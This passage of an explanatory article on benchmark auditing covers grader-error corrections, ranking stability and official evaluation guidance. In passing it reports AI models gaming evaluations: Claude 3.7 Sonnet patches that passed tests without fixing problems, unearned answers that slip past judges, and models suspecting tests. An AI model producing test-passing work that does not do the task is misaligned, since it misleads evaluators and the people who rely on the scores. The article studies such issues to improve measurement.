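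Reading a benchmark is a low-effort way to find faults, but it misses some. Without running agents as well, Dan and colleagues would have missed about a fifth of the 200 tasks they flagged in SWE-Bench Pro.

Each method can also correct a conclusion drawn from the other. Models' scores fell when researchers added supposedly irrelevant statements to school mathematics problems, but a closer look at the statements suggested that many were relevant. After reading transcripts from Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted the model's written claim that the internet was simulated, but changed its mind after replaying the incident with altered evidence.

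If researchers search for the same faults in two ways, the overlap between the results helps them estimate how many faults both searches missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The earlier estimate of about 158 wrong keys in the part of MMLU that Yue and Vance tested uses the same method. It implies that experts and models together had missed about 44, or more if both tend to overlook subtle errors.

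### Correcting a score for grader errors

Suppose a grader accepts a share s of good solutions and a share f of bad ones. If a model's true success rate is p, its expected score is

observed = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

Aggarwal and Hu used the same correction when they counted strict tasks. Applied to a model that scores 80%, with invented values for s and f, it gives these results:

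| Good solutions accepted (s) | Bad solutions accepted (f) | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 67% |

In the middle row, the two kinds of error cancel out. Of every 100 solutions, 80 are good and the grader rejects 8 of them, while 20 are bad and it accepts 8 of those. The score is correct, but only for a model with a true rate of 80%. A model with a true rate of 50% would score 65% with the same grader, so a real difference of 30 points between the two models would look like 15. The grader multiplies every difference by s − f, which is 0.5 here.

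Shrinking the differences doesn't change the order of the models if s and f are the same for all. METR's results suggest they may not be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fewer bad patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. Suppose two models each succeed 60% of the time and have an s of 0.9, but f is 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other. They would score 66% and 78%, even though neither model is better.

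To use the correction, evaluators need people to check a representative sample of solutions. If they took good solutions only from tasks that models tend to fail, unusually many of the tests would be strict, and they might estimate s at 0.6. With f at 0.3, the corrected score would be 167%, which is obviously wrong. An estimate of 0.8 would be more dangerous because it would give exactly 100%, which somebody might believe.

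The value of f depends just as much on which bad solutions the evaluators choose. Sediqin and colleagues' judge, for example, missed 5% of the unearned answers planted in one way and 96% of those planted in another. Neither figure measures how often the judge would miss unearned answers that agents produce themselves.

Small samples add further uncertainty. If f is estimated at 0.3 from a sample of 40 bad solutions, its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44. The true rate for the model that scores 80% could then be anywhere from 78% to 87%, even if s is known exactly.

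### Weaknesses in the checks themselves

Many audits begin with the items that models fail, as OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks did. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it can only raise scores. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, but 20 of its 100 failures were good solutions and 40 of its passes were bad ones. Auditing only the failures would raise its score from 80% to 84%, while auditing every item would lower it to 76%. Checking only passes, as Sediqin and colleagues did, can only lower scores.

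Reviewers also disagree, and the rule for combining their opinions can change the result. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it removed a task if any one of three developers objected to it. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, this rule would remove 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). This rule is acceptable for assembling a clean benchmark but is a poor way to estimate how many tasks are unfair.

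Some judgements are much less consistent than that. In the review of 445 benchmarks, agreement on whether a paper defined its construct was barely better than chance. To deal with this problem, METR included patches that the maintainers' own projects had once merged. Benchmark auditors could similarly include tasks already known to be sound and count how many the reviewers call broken.

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can, but different models make many of the same mistakes. On MMStar, two models that both got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so a second model's agreement may add little. Models used as judges also favour their own answers. Statisticians have developed ways to correct such biases with a small number of human labels, but Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, describes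 a limit to these corrections in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. When the judged models are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. A model judge could then reduce the standard error by at most about 29%, or save at most half of the human work for the same precision.

Many auditors also have a stake in the result, as OpenAI and Datacurve did with SWE-Bench Pro. The best safeguard is confirmation from someone with a different interest, which Scale AI provided when it found faults in its own benchmark.

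Findings about models can go out of date quickly, as Queen and Zou showed, whereas findings about errors in an answer key hold until somebody corrects the key. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the medical trial and METR's maintainer study, so researchers would have to repeat both studies to learn how large the gaps are now.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But he thinks they have still driven real progress, and could do so because the ranking of models is often much more stable than their scores.

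Some of the best evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been developing models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and might have tuned the models to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to create a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

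The researchers split the change in a model's error rate, L, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S is the original test set and D is the population of images it came from. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. The first part is the effect of tuning models to the original test images, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance in which new images were chosen. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only about one point.

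To separate the first two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If tuning to the test images were the cause, newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had had longer to tune them. Instead, the relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points. Every point gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones, so the better and generally newer models lost slightly less. The researchers concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

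The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, which started the surge of interest in deep learning in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but ranked 64th both times. Near the top, the original leader dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. Those two had been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images. The ranking therefore reliably separated strong models from weak ones, but not leading models with almost equal scores.

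Hardt describes an even harder test, which used a dataset called ImageNot. Researchers built it from noisy web material, chosen to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science through their rankings more than their scores.

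He doubts that this stability extends to language models. Outsiders don't know what a language model was trained on, so a weaker model may have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. Developers also combine many tasks into one ranking, and the result can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the ranking uses each model's average place.

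| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only: A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A and B only: B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| After C and D join: A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| After C and D join: B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

C and D come last on the first two tasks but rank below B and above A on the third. Adding them puts B ahead of A overall, although neither A nor B has changed.

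The problem of unequal practice may be easier to solve. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Before the training, the average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After the training, the average was 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

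This supports Hardt's argument, but he is one of the researchers, and the study has limits. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest. Benchmarks agree more easily on how to rank models that vary this much than on how to rank a few leading ones. The team also left out six benchmarks where the extra training had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. And the new rankings show which model would be best after training for a task, while someone who plans to use a model as it comes needs to know how good it is now.

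The choice of training data can also change a model's score considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on four data sets, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points. They propose letting models practise on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. A model is given one solved example, then rewarded whenever its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often.

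With this method, two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked models very differently gave much more similar rankings. Versions of a Qwen model given further training to reason had beaten the original by 27 points on average. That lead almost vanished, though one version, trained on the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel take the smaller gap as a sign that much of the lead came from familiarity with the task. But the practice may also have taught the original model some of what the other versions had already learned.

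The earlier cases also give mixed evidence on whether rankings hold. Repairs to Terminal-Bench moved scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking almost unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, looser tests could change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. Two coding models that tied in one harness were 32 points apart in another, and MedQA scores barely predicted which model would do best on real hospital notes. Rankings seem most dependable when the models are far apart and the setting stays the same. Even with a perfect ranking, a hospital would not know whether the best model is good enough to use.

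### What official guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary draft guide to benchmark evaluations of language models and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

Advice aimed at outside evaluators followed in July in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is meant to complement the US guide. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It asks evaluators to do the following, among other things:

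- Define the construct before testing, and explain why the tasks and scoring rule suit it.
- Inspect test items by hand where possible, and consider the risk of contamination.
- Start with small runs, and keep full records of what the model and any model-based grader wrote.
- Compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample.
- Report uncertainty, and any signs that a model suspected a test.

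Several of these steps address faults described in earlier sections. Reading the items in bAbI, for example, could have revealed that some answers needed two words when the instructions allowed only one. If Kapoor and colleagues had first read the records of a small set of runs, they might have found the leaked examples in their τ-bench harness before paying for a full set.

The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final test. Separating the items prevents this source of bias but makes the score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 items, only 100 to 150 would remain for the final test, so the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4.0.

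The International Network's advice to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and unusual outputs, could introduce the bias described above. The network also recommends automated searches for cheating, which would catch some undeserved passes, but reading a random sample of ordinary passes would also be useful.

The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, and how to interpret results. For most questions about agents, it refers readers to other work. Many of the hardest problems in the eight cases therefore fall outside it.

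Two NIST drafts also cover some of these areas. In August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build assessments around their own goals. The second draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The medical trial and METR's timing of developers both measured uplift. NIST is accepting comments on the second draft until 22 February 2027.

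The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets broader requirements. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluators meant to test rather than a fault in the set-up. External validity means that the result also holds in real-world conditions. The studies of maintainers and patients show that this can be difficult to establish.

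### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a simpler rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would accompany the score wherever it appears and would cover:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which details the tests require but the instructions omit
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks of the solutions
- how much uncertainty remains
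- a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

The proposal is for people who rely on benchmark scores without studying the benchmarks. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have been trained on some of the fixes, or that OpenAI has stopped recommending the benchmark.

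When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote with Claude Opus 4.7. Such notes warn readers, but readers would also need a second score, calculated without the suspect tasks, to see how much those tasks affect the result.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 4.6-point difference is meaningful.

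Publishing a benchmark's tasks makes contamination more likely, but its makers can keep the tasks private and still publish their review methods and error rates. They can also release a sample of the tasks, as Pigott did with *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They have much less reason to withhold results for individual tasks when the benchmark is already public. If OpenAI had published its verdict and the leading model's result for each SWE-Bench Pro task, readers could have counted how many broken tasks that model passed, whereas the totals let them work out only a minimum.
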